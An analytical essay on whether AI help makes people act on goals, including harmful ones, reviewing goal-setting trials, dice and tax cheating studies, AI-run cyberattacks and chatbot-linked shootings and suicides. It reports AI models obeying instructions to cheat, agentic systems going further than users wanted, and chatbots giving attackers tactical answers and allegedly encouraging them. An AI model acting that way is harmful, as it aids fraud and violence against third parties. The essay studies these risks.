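For *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) recruited 470 American adults who hadn't made New Year's resolutions that year. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about the past year. The researchers then randomly assigned half to write three personal goals based on their reflections. The rest received three goals that OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 had drawn up from their reflections, and copied them out word for word so that both groups did a similar amount of typing.

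The AI's goals were much better by the usual standards. A second AI model scored each goal on how specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound it was, and human raters found a similar gap in a sample of 90 goals. But people cared less about the AI's goals and did less to achieve them.

| | Wrote their own goals | Received the AI's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the goals (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
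| Psychological ownership (1 to 7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Confidence in achieving the goals (1 to 7) | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Acted on at least two of the three goals | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The last row comes from the 332 people who answered a second survey two weeks later. The gap between 72.8% and 46.6% is equivalent to an effect size (d) of about 0.62, almost as large as the average benefit of planning in Gollwitzer and Sheeran's review, but here the AI group did worse. The AI group also remembered their goals less accurately, even though the AI's goals contained more numbers and deadlines to remember them by.

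Some of the gap may come from how the researchers measured action. People reported what they had done, and one "concrete action" towards a goal was enough to count. People can more easily find something that counts towards a loose goal than a precise one, which would favour those who wrote their own goals. Having to copy out someone else's text may also have annoyed people. I doubt these problems explain a gap of 26 percentage points, but they could have widened it.

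Chi and colleagues attribute much of the difference to people feeling less ownership of goals they receive from an AI, which makes them less likely to act. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. Ownership accounted for at least 84% of the gaps in commitment and confidence, but only 32% of the gap in action. Better-written goals did not raise commitment or confidence.

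The 32% is a rough estimate, and the part of the effect that passes through ownership could plausibly be close to zero or about twice as large. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign who felt ownership, only who received the AI's goals. Suppose the AI misread a reflection and told a woman who wanted more time with her children to learn Spanish. She would feel little ownership of the goal and do little about it, in both cases because she didn't want to learn Spanish.

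The loss of ownership from AI authorship was larger among people low in self-efficacy, the belief that one can accomplish what one sets out to do. This loss reduced commitment by an estimated 1.57 points among people one standard deviation below the average in self-efficacy, and by 1.01 points among people one standard deviation above it.

Chi and colleagues note that people who doubt themselves are also the most likely to ask an AI for help. If the same is true of people who want to do harm, those most likely to ask for a plan might be the least motivated by the plan they get. However, this analysis covered ownership and commitment, and didn't test whether self-efficacy changed how many people acted.

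The experiment is hard to apply to harmful intentions mainly because the AI chose the goals as well as wording them. The instructions for the reflection didn't include a question about what people wanted to achieve, so the AI had to guess. Someone who asks a chatbot to help plan revenge has already chosen the goal, and would presumably still feel that it was theirs even if the chatbot wrote the plan.

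The experiment also didn't include a group that set no goals. The rate for such a group might have been well below 46.6%, so the AI's goals may have been worse than people's own but still better than having none.

### A coach that asks questions

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, did include a group without help. They randomly assigned 517 employed adults, mostly in Britain and the United States, to set three career goals for the coming month in one of three ways:

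- One group simply typed in their goals.
- Another first answered five written questions about their career, what energised them, their priorities and what might get in the way. They had to spend at least 20 minutes on this.
- The third discussed similar topics with "Leon", an AI career coach built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and worked out their goals in the conversation. It lasted about 22 minutes on average.

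Two weeks later, 323 people who had passed the attention checks rated their progress from 1 to 7. The averages were 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support. The coach's advantage was statistically significant over no support (d = 0.33) but not over the questionnaire (d = 0.08). With groups of this size, the true difference between the coach and the questionnaire could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.18 to 0.35. Much of the coach's benefit may therefore have come from making people think about their goals for 20 minutes, which a written questionnaire can also do.

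Dropouts could have hidden some of the coach's benefit. In the questionnaire group, 53 people dropped out during the first session, probably because of the 20-minute minimum. Those who stayed may have been more persistent than people in the other groups, and would then have made more progress whatever help they got.

The coach did differ from the questionnaire in how accountable it made people feel. People who had talked to Leon agreed more strongly with statements such as that the system would hold them accountable for achieving their goals (d = 0.43 compared with the questionnaire). Schimpf and colleagues estimate how much this contributed to progress by multiplying two numbers:

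**0.51 points more accountability × 0.29 points of progress per point of accountability ≈ 0.15 points of progress**

Progress in the two groups differed by only 0.11 points on a seven-point scale. Felt accountability would explain all of that difference and slightly more, but the difference is very small. Compared with no support, the coach raised accountability even more (d = 0.68), yet accountability didn't explain a significant part of the progress there. As with ownership, the researchers couldn't assign the feeling at random. People who were already determined to make progress may have taken the conversation more seriously and felt more accountable as a result.

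Still, the trial offers limited evidence that telling a chatbot about a plan creates some of the pressure that comes from telling another person, though the average accountability rating across the three groups was only 3.5 out of 7. A chatbot that took an interest in someone's plan to hurt a colleague might therefore make it a little harder for them to back out, while one that objected might make it easier, since people can also feel answerable to someone who disapproves.

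### Better plans and weaker intentions

Unlike these two experiments, an earlier one focused on if-then plans. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Maier and colleagues, 2026), 543 people in Britain each chose a goal and made an if-then plan with one of five chatbots. The simplest explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, then recorded whatever the person typed. The next took people through the process step by step from a fixed script. The other three added suggestions, feedback or both from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

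The chatbots that gave feedback didn't move on until the plan was precise. If someone wrote that they would act "this evening", the chatbot asked for a more specific time. Trained raters then scored each plan from 0 to 4, according to whether it had a cue, an action, a clear link between them, and a time and place.

| Type of help | Quality of the if-then plan | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|
| Form only | 0.85 | 5.87 |
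| Scripted steps | 2.11 | 5.56 |
| Scripted steps and AI suggestions | 1.79 | 5.52 |
| Scripted steps and AI feedback | 3.29 | 5.36 |
| All of these | 3.24 | 5.22 |

Feedback greatly improved people's plans, while suggestions made no detectable difference. None of the chatbots raised commitment to the goal. People who got every kind of help had significantly weaker intentions to act than people who only filled in the form, by about half a standard deviation.

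Schimpf and colleagues suggest that commitment may have dropped because working out the details made people realise how much effort the goal would take, or because the chatbot's persistent questions made the goal feel less like their own choice. They add that such a drop can be healthy if it comes from a more realistic view of the goal. Another, simpler explanation may be that the researchers asked people whether they intended to carry out the particular action they had written down. It is easier to agree that you intend to exercise than that you intend to run five kilometres at seven on Tuesday morning.

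This result may differ from the evidence that planning closes people's minds to second thoughts because the planners in that research had already decided on their projects, while these participants had to name a goal on the spot. Planning may discourage people who are undecided and strengthen the resolve of those who have decided. If so, it could deter someone who is only considering an attack and help someone committed to one.

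The researchers didn't follow people up, so it is unclear whether those with better plans went on to do more or less. In Webb and Sheeran's experiments, behaviour changed a little over half as much as intentions. If a fall in intentions works the same way, a drop of half a standard deviation would reduce behaviour by a little under 0.3 standard deviations. The average benefit of an if-then plan in the 2006 review would more than make up for that, but the benefits in the large field trials would not.

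### Writing the plan, asking for it and checking on it

The three experiments look less contradictory once the things an AI can do are separated.

| What the AI does | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the goals | People writing their own | Fewer people act |
| Asks questions while people set their goals | No support | More progress |
| Asks questions while people set their goals | Written questions | No detectable difference in progress |
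| Corrects people's if-then plans | A plain form | Better plans, weaker intentions, behaviour unknown |
| Checks in over the following weeks | No check-ins | Not tested |

When an AI writes the whole plan, the user seems to lose much of the motivation that comes from thinking it through. An AI that asks questions leaves the thinking to the user, which can help, though perhaps no more than a good worksheet would. Chi and colleagues therefore recommend that AI tools improve people's drafts instead of writing the first one. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that asked someone when and where they would commit a crime might do more to get them started than one that wrote a complete plan, even though the complete plan would look worse to an evaluator.

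The last row of the table may matter most. Leon made people feel that someone would hold them to their goals, but the trial involved only one conversation, followed by a survey two weeks later. Schimpf and colleagues cite a review of 138 experiments in which getting people to monitor their progress had an average effect of 0.40, and a larger effect when others could see that progress. A chatbot could provide that kind of monitoring for months by asking every few days how a plan was going.

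In real conversations, people also rarely copy out an AI's text unchanged. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, watched and interviewed 14 people who used ChatGPT to plan things like losing weight, visiting Japan and learning to make films. ChatGPT's plans were often too general or too idealised. For example, it planned a daytime arrival for a man who was due to arrive at night. People responded by adding details about their lives, asking for changes, and checking facts elsewhere.

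Some participants found the help motivating. One felt more in control after ChatGPT divided a big goal into small tasks, but said that overly detailed plans made them anxious. The researchers didn't record whether anyone carried out their plan, and they supplied some or all of the prompts for most participants, so the study is only weak evidence about what people do by themselves.

Correcting a bad plan might restore some of the sense of ownership people lose when an AI writes it. Chi and colleagues cite research on AI writing tools in which people felt more ownership of a text when they had more influence over it or wrote longer, more detailed prompts. A person planning to harm someone they know would have to supply a lot of detail, such as who the victim is and when the victim is alone, and might therefore come to see the plan as their own work.

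If-then plans may also depend less on ownership than goals do. A person has to remember the plan for the cue to trigger the response, but may not need to have written it. Schimpf and colleagues cite earlier studies as evidence that people's own if-then plans work less well than plans they make with professional guidance. Forgetting could still be a problem, since Chi and colleagues found that people forgot more of what the AI had written. But a user can reopen the conversation to reread the plan, or ask for a reminder.

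The best test of this would let people choose their own goal, then randomly assign them to make an if-then plan themselves, receive one from an AI, or do neither. None of these three experiments made that comparison. My guess is that an AI-written plan for a goal the person already has works less well than a plan they make themselves, but better than no plan.

### Harmful ideas made with AI

All of this evidence concerns goals people are happy to tell a researcher about. The experiments closest to harmful plans come from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a University of Nebraska at Omaha research centre funded by the US Department of Homeland Security.

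In *AI Made Me Do It?*, Theobald, d'Amato and colleagues asked 180 people to come up with a prank against a fictional rival team. Participants first had five minutes to gather information. For this, 64 could use a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, 47 could put questions to a talking avatar, and 69 had only a digital notebook. The people with the notebook produced more harmful ideas than the people with AI, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

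Theobald and colleagues conclude that publicly available AI prevented harmful ideas. That may be right, since developers train such models to steer people away from harm. But participants using the AI also spent some of their five minutes reading its answers, while the notebook group could spend the whole time on their own ideas. Using the chatbot to evaluate ideas was also associated with more harmful pranks. If participants chose how to use it, those with nastier ideas may simply have been more interested in having them evaluated.

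People who used the chatbot to generate ideas also ended up in a less positive mood. Nguyen, Walters and colleagues (2022) found that people were more willing to carry out a harmful idea when they had enjoyed inventing it, but only if they saw their targets as more human-like. An AI that makes inventing harmful ideas less enjoyable might therefore make some people less willing to act on them, although the finding about chatbot users' mood came from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating.

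A prank on an imaginary team is very different from an attack, and the experiment measured how harmful people's ideas were, not whether they would act on them. A newer NCITE study, *Examining Agentic AI-Human Collaboration in Malevolent Creativity* (d'Amato, Theobald and colleagues, 2026), comes a step closer. People handed harmful planning tasks to an autonomous AI system, one that can make decisions and take steps without being told each time. The system then acted against the user's intentions or went further than the user had wanted.

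People's desire to act on the system's output depended heavily on the output itself and on whether the system behaved as they had expected. Their trust in the system depended more on attitudes they already held. So the same person might be willing to act on one AI plan and not another, even if their general opinion of AI stayed the same.

Ownership could be part of the explanation. People tend to feel that something is theirs when they control it, know it well and have put effort into it, and a system that ignores instructions takes away that control. But the effect of low ownership could be different for harmful acts, because someone who doesn't feel that a plan is their own may feel less eager to carry it out but also less guilty about doing so.

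People who say they want to carry out a harmful plan may never attempt it. Telling a researcher that you would like to take revenge is easy, and people often fail to act even on harmless intentions. *Malevolent Creativity and Malevolent Innovation*, a review of research in this field, uses separate terms for inventing harmful ideas and implementing them, and describes the link between the two as tenuous. A system that made people say they were keener to act might raise the attempt rate slightly, or not at all.

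NCITE's *Malevolent Creativity* project includes an experiment that could help explain the prank result. Participants get either a harmful or a neutral task, and either a censored or an uncensored AI model. If people with the uncensored model come up with more harmful ideas, safety training probably made the chatbot users' pranks milder. Another experiment will vary the AI's apparent personality, including how agreeable it seems.

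*Malevolent Creativity* (Hunter and Elson, 2025), an earlier summary of the project, also proposed comparing people who use AI to gather information or plan with people who let it come up with the ideas. That is close to the difference between helping someone plan and planning for them. But it proposed measuring how much harmful thinking the AI produced, so even a clear result would not show the attempt rate.

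## Whether handing the work to an AI makes wrongdoing more likely

An AI agent, a system that can use software and take a series of steps by itself, may carry out a plan for the person who wants the result. A man who hands a fraud to an agent doesn't have to remember to start, write to dozens of victims or keep going after a bad week. If the agent works, he gets past the intention-behaviour gap with a single instruction. He may also feel less responsible, because he didn't lie to anyone himself.

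Delegation could therefore make wrongdoing more likely by saving effort or by easing guilt. It also makes behavioural uplift harder to separate from capability uplift, because the agent may have skills the person lacks, even though the person learns nothing. Researchers can rule out skill as the explanation by using a task that anyone could do alone.

### Cheating at dice through a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants in the United States saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported the numbers. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Reporting honestly earned 35 cents in total, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

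In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple machine in one of three ways:

- They wrote rules that set which number the machine would report for each possible roll.
- They chose one of three sets of example reports to train it on. One set was honest, one sometimes inflated the rolls, and one always reported a six.
- They gave it a goal by setting a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

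In a second study, 801 people did the same task, but those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, whichever kind they were offered. Their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study. The rates below are approximate, and the last column converts them with the formula used earlier for the planning trials.

| Who or what reported the rolls | Honest | Cheated at least partly | d, compared with reporting in person |
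|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 95% | 5% | |
| A machine following rules | 75% | 25% | 1.0 |
| A machine trained on examples | 50% | 50% | 1.6 |
| A machine given a goal | 15% | 85% | 2.6 |

The largest effect is nearly twice that of the tetanus study, but the dial probably exaggerates it. Only one of the seven positions counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. Someone who stopped one notch short of full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. The pattern still held when the researchers compared the numbers people reported instead of sorting people into categories.

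Encouragement from an AI seems to matter less than delegation. *Replication Report*, which reran the analysis of a 2024 experiment by Leib and colleagues, confirms that advice promoting dishonesty increased it by about 15%. Knowing whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no difference.

People who reported honestly in the dice experiments mostly seem to have done so because they didn't want to lie, since reporting a false six takes no more skill or persistence than reporting a true two. That fits the view that restraint decides who acts, but the experiments also suggest that changing how people give an instruction can remove much of that restraint.

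### Getting a lie without asking for one

Köbis and colleagues argue that people turn down profitable lies partly to avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone writing rules has to spell out that a 2 should become a 6, while someone using the dial only asks for profit and the machine works out which numbers to change. The person using the dial can then believe, or at least say, that they never told the machine to lie. The researchers also mention a real rental pricing algorithm, marketed as a way to raise prices at every opportunity, that engaged in unlawful price fixing.

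Vagueness can't fully explain the cheating, though, because people who wrote rules had to state the lie outright and still cheated more than people who reported in person. The researchers hadn't expected this. Perhaps people find it easier to set up a lie once than to tell it ten times.

Most people now instruct AI models in ordinary language, which can be vague. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and an AI model. By their own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, far below the 85% with the dial, and they didn't ask for significantly more cheating from the AI than from the human. Independent raters put the share at 40%, mainly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then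 added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Someone who writes this may not think of it as a request to cheat.

It is less certain that guilt explains the results. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern in the answers. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes another way AI could change behaviour, in which people's preferences stay fixed while AI changes which actions are available and what people gain from them.

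People who delegate to an AI may still be blamed for the outcome. In the experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), observers held a person more responsible for a bad moral outcome when the person's teammate was an AI than when it was another human. Expecting this could discourage people from delegating. But the observers were judging other people's mistakes, while the dice results depend on how people can justify their own behavior to themselves.

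### Accomplices that don't refuse

A person who needs help to do wrong has to find someone willing, and many people refuse. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to AI models and to 975 human agents, who earned money for following them. They then repeated the comparison with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income. They knew that 35% of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross, so cheating now took money from a charity that most of them supported.

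When told to cheat fully, human agents complied about 25% to 40% of the time across the two tasks, while the AI models complied about 95% of the time in the dice task and 60% in the tax task. People also asked machines to cheat slightly more in the tax task, telling them to declare 82.9% of income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

Warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't end it. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's message, worked best, but a developer can't easily write a separate ban for every kind of wrongdoing. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had much less effect on most models.

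These experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are all long out of date. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested seven newer models in teams of AI agents. When a teammate stayed silent, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash always did. The experiment tested how agents respond to their teammates, not whether they obey a dishonest person, so it isn't a replication. But it suggests that models now differ widely in their willingness to cheat.

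A well-behaved model offers little protection if users can switch to another. In an additional experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people could choose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

### The rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026

AI agents now do much of the labour in some cyberattacks, so cybercrime can show what happens when an agent takes over days of work, which the dice experiments can't. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency said attackers had become faster and more persistent at low cost, but none of the attacks were novel. In one attack on a healthcare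 organisation in Argentina, the attacker chose the target and gave an AI model only basic instructions, and the agent found a way in within 90 minutes.

Figures from Japan suggest a steep rise in data breaches. *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com staff article, reports that the country's privacy regulator received fewer than 200 breach reports a month from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September. The daily rate therefore rose roughly fivefold, from about 10 in September to about 52 in early October. *Double Trouble* says that AI is thought to have played a part in many of the breaches, but the regulator's totals don't separate those cases from the rest.

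Each company affected by a breach files its own report, so one attack on a shared service can produce many reports. The number of reports therefore doesn't measure the number of attacks, let alone attackers. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes one attack, on 13 November, that caused breaches at about 2,200 companies. The regulator's figures also depend on when companies discover a breach, and news of other attacks may prompt them to look.

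A Reuters survey of 16 security companies found a smaller rise, of 30% to 100% (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*). Some of those companies were too busy to take new clients, so their caseloads may understate the increase.

### More attackers, more attempts or more skill

Suppose 1,000 attackers make ten attempts each and 5% of attempts succeed, resulting in 500 breaches. Doubling the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, or the success rate would raise the total to 1,000, so no one could tell from the number of breaches alone which of the three had changed.

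The best-supported explanation is that each attacker makes more attempts. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that it was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to AI. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. TechRadar's *Hackers are using AI to launch so many attacks* describes attackers who were too busy to collect ransoms, apparently because their agents had sped up the break-ins more than the work that follows. But a gang could also have too many victims because more of its attempts succeed.

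The evidence is mixed on whether AI reduces the skill attackers need. The FBI warned, in an alert reproduced in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), that one AI tool lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC said the tools its AI agents use give the typical attacker no new capability. But the agency also said that agents contribute to "an uplift in capability" because they search exhaustively and learn from failure instantly. Both agencies could be right if AI mainly saves experienced attackers time but gives beginners new abilities.

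There is little direct evidence that more people are acting on an intention they already held. According to the FBI alert, by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 installations of the tool exposed on the internet. This number is a poor estimate of how many attackers there are, because one person can run several installations, some may belong to legitimate security testers, and others are hidden. The tool's developer withdrew it in October, but copies kept circulating, so the withdrawal did not show whether attacks fall when such a tool disappears.

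The three explanations make different predictions:

| What to measure | More people act | Each attacker tries more often | Attackers gain skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of separate attackers | Rises | Stays the same | May rise, if beginners join in |
| Attempts per attacker | Stays the same | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Share of attempts that succeed | Stays the same or falls | Stays the same or falls | Rises |
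| Newcomers' skills before they used AI | Already sufficient | Few newcomers | Often insufficient |

Defenders could measure some of this. The NCSC says that AI-run attacks are "noisy", or easy to detect, so security companies should be able to count failed attempts as well as successful ones. Identifying the attackers is harder. Analysts told CyberScoop that attackers increasingly build custom software for each target, which makes it harder to recognise the same group from one attack to the next.

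The last row matters most for behavioural uplift. Suppose a trained programmer had wanted to rob a former employer for years and knew how, but did it only when an agent could do the work in an evening. AI would then have helped the programmer follow through on a crime they already knew how to commit. If the robber couldn't program, the same crime would look like capability uplift. Court records and seized computers could help distinguish such cases, but this evidence would arrive slowly and cover only people who were caught.

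Most of the rise in attacks probably comes from people who were already attacking and can now attack more often. If so, AI has increased the number of attempts but not the share of people who make them. Agents would have helped people persist who had already overcome their doubts, and the rise would be little evidence about people who hadn't.

### Harm that nobody can delegate

The dice and tax experiments involved small lies for small sums. *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview about the research published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, says that cheating in the dice task predicts fare-dodging, skipping work and deceptive selling. The results are therefore relevant to petty fraud, but they are much weaker evidence about someone who wants to injure another person, because a person who gives an AI a vague instruction may still feel responsible for serious harm.

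After trying both tasks in person and through agents, 74% of participants said they would rather do the work themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. Someone who wants revenge may care even more about carrying it out themselves. An agent can also leave a record of what its user asked for. Some of the systems in NCITE's study of harmful planning went further than their users wanted.

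An AI agent could help prepare an assault, but the attacker would still have to travel, face the victim and go through with it. Fraud and online harassment don't require the offender to be physically present, so delegating them could remove most of the points at which a person might stop.

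## What attacks and suicides involving chatbots can show

In the known cases of violence involving chatbots, people carried out the attacks themselves and used the chatbot for advice or company. Their conversations are the closest thing to direct evidence about harmful intentions, since some of these people went on to hurt someone.

A chatbot could have given the people in these cases facts, a plan, encouragement, or a place to rehearse the act over weeks or months. Facts can make someone more capable of the act. The other kinds of help are more likely to raise the chance that they go through with it, but are harder to document. Many of the claims about them come from lawsuits, where the victims' lawyers choose what to quote.

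### Five cases of violence

In January 2025, a suicidal man who had served in the military blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. According to Mother Jones (2026), he had used ChatGPT for feedback on explosives and on evading surveillance. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, responded that the chatbot had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity. The published accounts describe ChatGPT giving him facts, with no sign that it encouraged him or that he used it to rehearse the attack.

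In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. WCTV, a local television station, obtained the accused man's ChatGPT conversations from a state's attorney's office. He had written about suicidal thoughts, asked what happens to school shooters in court, and asked when the student union was busiest. About three minutes before the shooting began, he asked a practical question about his gun, and ChatGPT answered in detail.

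These answers are all facts, but the one about when the student union is busiest also supplies the "when" and "where" of a plan. The last answer probably did little to strengthen his intention, because he was about to start shooting. It could still have removed an obstacle that would have made him give up, but we can't tell from the logs whether it did.

A widow's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT helped the Florida State University shooter plan his attack, and a wounded student has also sued (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the shooter was planning and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replies that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't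 Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

In May 2025, a 16-year-old boy in Finland stabbed three girls at his school. CNN, citing court documents, reported that he had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare, making hundreds of queries about tactics, hiding evidence and past mass killings. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* adds that he used a chatbot to refine a manifesto and an operational plan. This is the best-supported example of planning help. Four months also gave him ample time to rehearse the attack in his mind, but researching an attack isn't the same as imagining it, and these reports don't describe a chatbot encouraging him.

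In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed two relatives at home and six people at a secondary school in the small Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, and then killed herself. OpenAI has confirmed that its automated system flagged her account in June 2025 for describing scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police, but the company decided the risk wasn't "credible and imminent" and only banned the account. She opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered after the attack.

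It is less certain what the chatbot wrote to her. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026) summarises a September report by Mother Jones that Van Rootselaar imagined mass murder with ChatGPT for months. A second report, in November, described the chatbot praising a gun accessory she had made. If these reports are accurate, this is the clearest known case of rehearsal with a chatbot, and the chatbot also encouraged her. But the November report relied on unnamed sources, and the September one didn't disclose its sources, as Brandon Sun's *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) points out.

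A court ruling of 3 December 2026 makes the reports more credible. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the judge wrote that media coverage had already made many of the communications public. She ordered that the logs be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, which she described as involving "tactical advice and operational guidance". Outsiders should then be able to check much of what the press has reported about encouragement and rehearsal.

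OpenAI faces 37 claims from survivors and families, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*, as well as a suit by the province of British Columbia. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police and that company leaders vetoed this. In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, denies that the executive the plaintiffs blame had any part in the decision. He also calls it "completely untrue" that the people making such decisions don't prioritise safety.

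OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). That argument is unrelated to whether the conversations affected what Van Rootselaar did. A coroner's inquest will examine the role of AI, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

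**North Carolina, November 2026.** James Gates sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to kill him. He claims that the chatbot "acted as an echo chamber" for her suspicions about him (Daily Pioneer, *US man sues OpenAI*) and then wrote her a "personalized plan" (Law360, *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). Screenshots filed with the complaint reportedly include factual answers and a reassuring reply from ChatGPT.

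Prosecutors charged Gates's wife with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. It is therefore not established that anyone tried to kill Gates, let alone that ChatGPT contributed. OpenAI says it has banned the user and given information to the police.

### Suicides and delusions

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him for months, gave him information, helped him plan, and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, the family's law firm.

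In its answer to the court, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of the terms of use, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. If the thoughts did begin before he used ChatGPT, it can't have been their source, but it could still have influenced whether he acted on them.

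Other families have brought similar suits. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's suit over her daughter's death, and Tech Justice Law (2026) announced another over the death of a 15-year-old. A California court has combined several of these cases into one proceeding, according to OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work*.

Some lawsuits allege that a chatbot helped create a harmful intention. In Connecticut, a man killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusion that she had tried to poison him. Another lawsuit alleges that Google's Gemini sent a delusional man on "missions", one of which took him, armed, to the area around Miami airport. Google said its safeguards generally perform well but that AI models aren't perfect. If these claims are true, the chatbots increased the number of people with harmful intentions,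 which isn't behavioural uplift.

The evidence for each kind of help is uneven:

| Case | Facts | A plan | Encouragement | Rehearsal over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Documented | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Florida State University | Documented | Alleged, though the logs include a question about timing | Alleged | Unclear |
| Finland | Documented | Documented | Not reported | Possible, given four months of use |
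| Tumbler Ridge | Supported by the court ruling | Alleged | Reported by the press | Partly confirmed by OpenAI |
| North Carolina | Alleged, with screenshots | Alleged | Alleged, with screenshots | Not reported |
| *Raine* | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged |

The evidence that chatbots helped is strongest when they provided facts, partly because that kind of help is easiest to recognise. Readers of a chat log can easily see that a chatbot answered a question about a weapon, but they may disagree about whether a sympathetic reply was encouragement. Even a complete log can't show what the person would have done without the help.

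### What a collection of cases leaves out

Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* reports that the Gates suit brings the number of homicides ChatGPT is accused of abetting to ten in less than two years, although that count includes Gates, who is alive. Lawyers and journalists found these cases because something terrible had apparently happened.Turning them into a rate would require knowing how many people had similar conversations and did nothing, and estimating the chatbot's effect would also require knowing in how many of the ten cases the person would have acted anyway.

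In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Nearly all of them must have survived the week, because about 14,000 people worldwide die by suicide in a typical week.

Some deaths will also follow conversations with ChatGPT by coincidence. Its users are roughly a tenth of the world's population, so if they died by suicide at the average rate and ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, about 1,400 of them would still die that way each week. Some would have discussed suicide with it, and their logs would be just as painful to read. ChatGPT could still be raising the suicide rate among its users. Even a 1% increase would mean about 14 more deaths a week, and no collection of individual cases could reveal it.

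There isn't even a rough estimate of this kind for violence. To see what a comparison group would add, suppose that 100,000 people want to attack someone and 100 of them do. Investigators find that 60 of the 100 attackers had discussed the attack with a chatbot. To interpret that figure, we need to know how many of the people who didn't attack anyone had also discussed an attack with a chatbot. The numbers below are invented.

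| | Attacked | Didn't attack | Share who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed it with a chatbot | 60 | 19,940 | 0.30% |
| Didn't discuss it with a chatbot | 40 | 79,960 | 0.05% |

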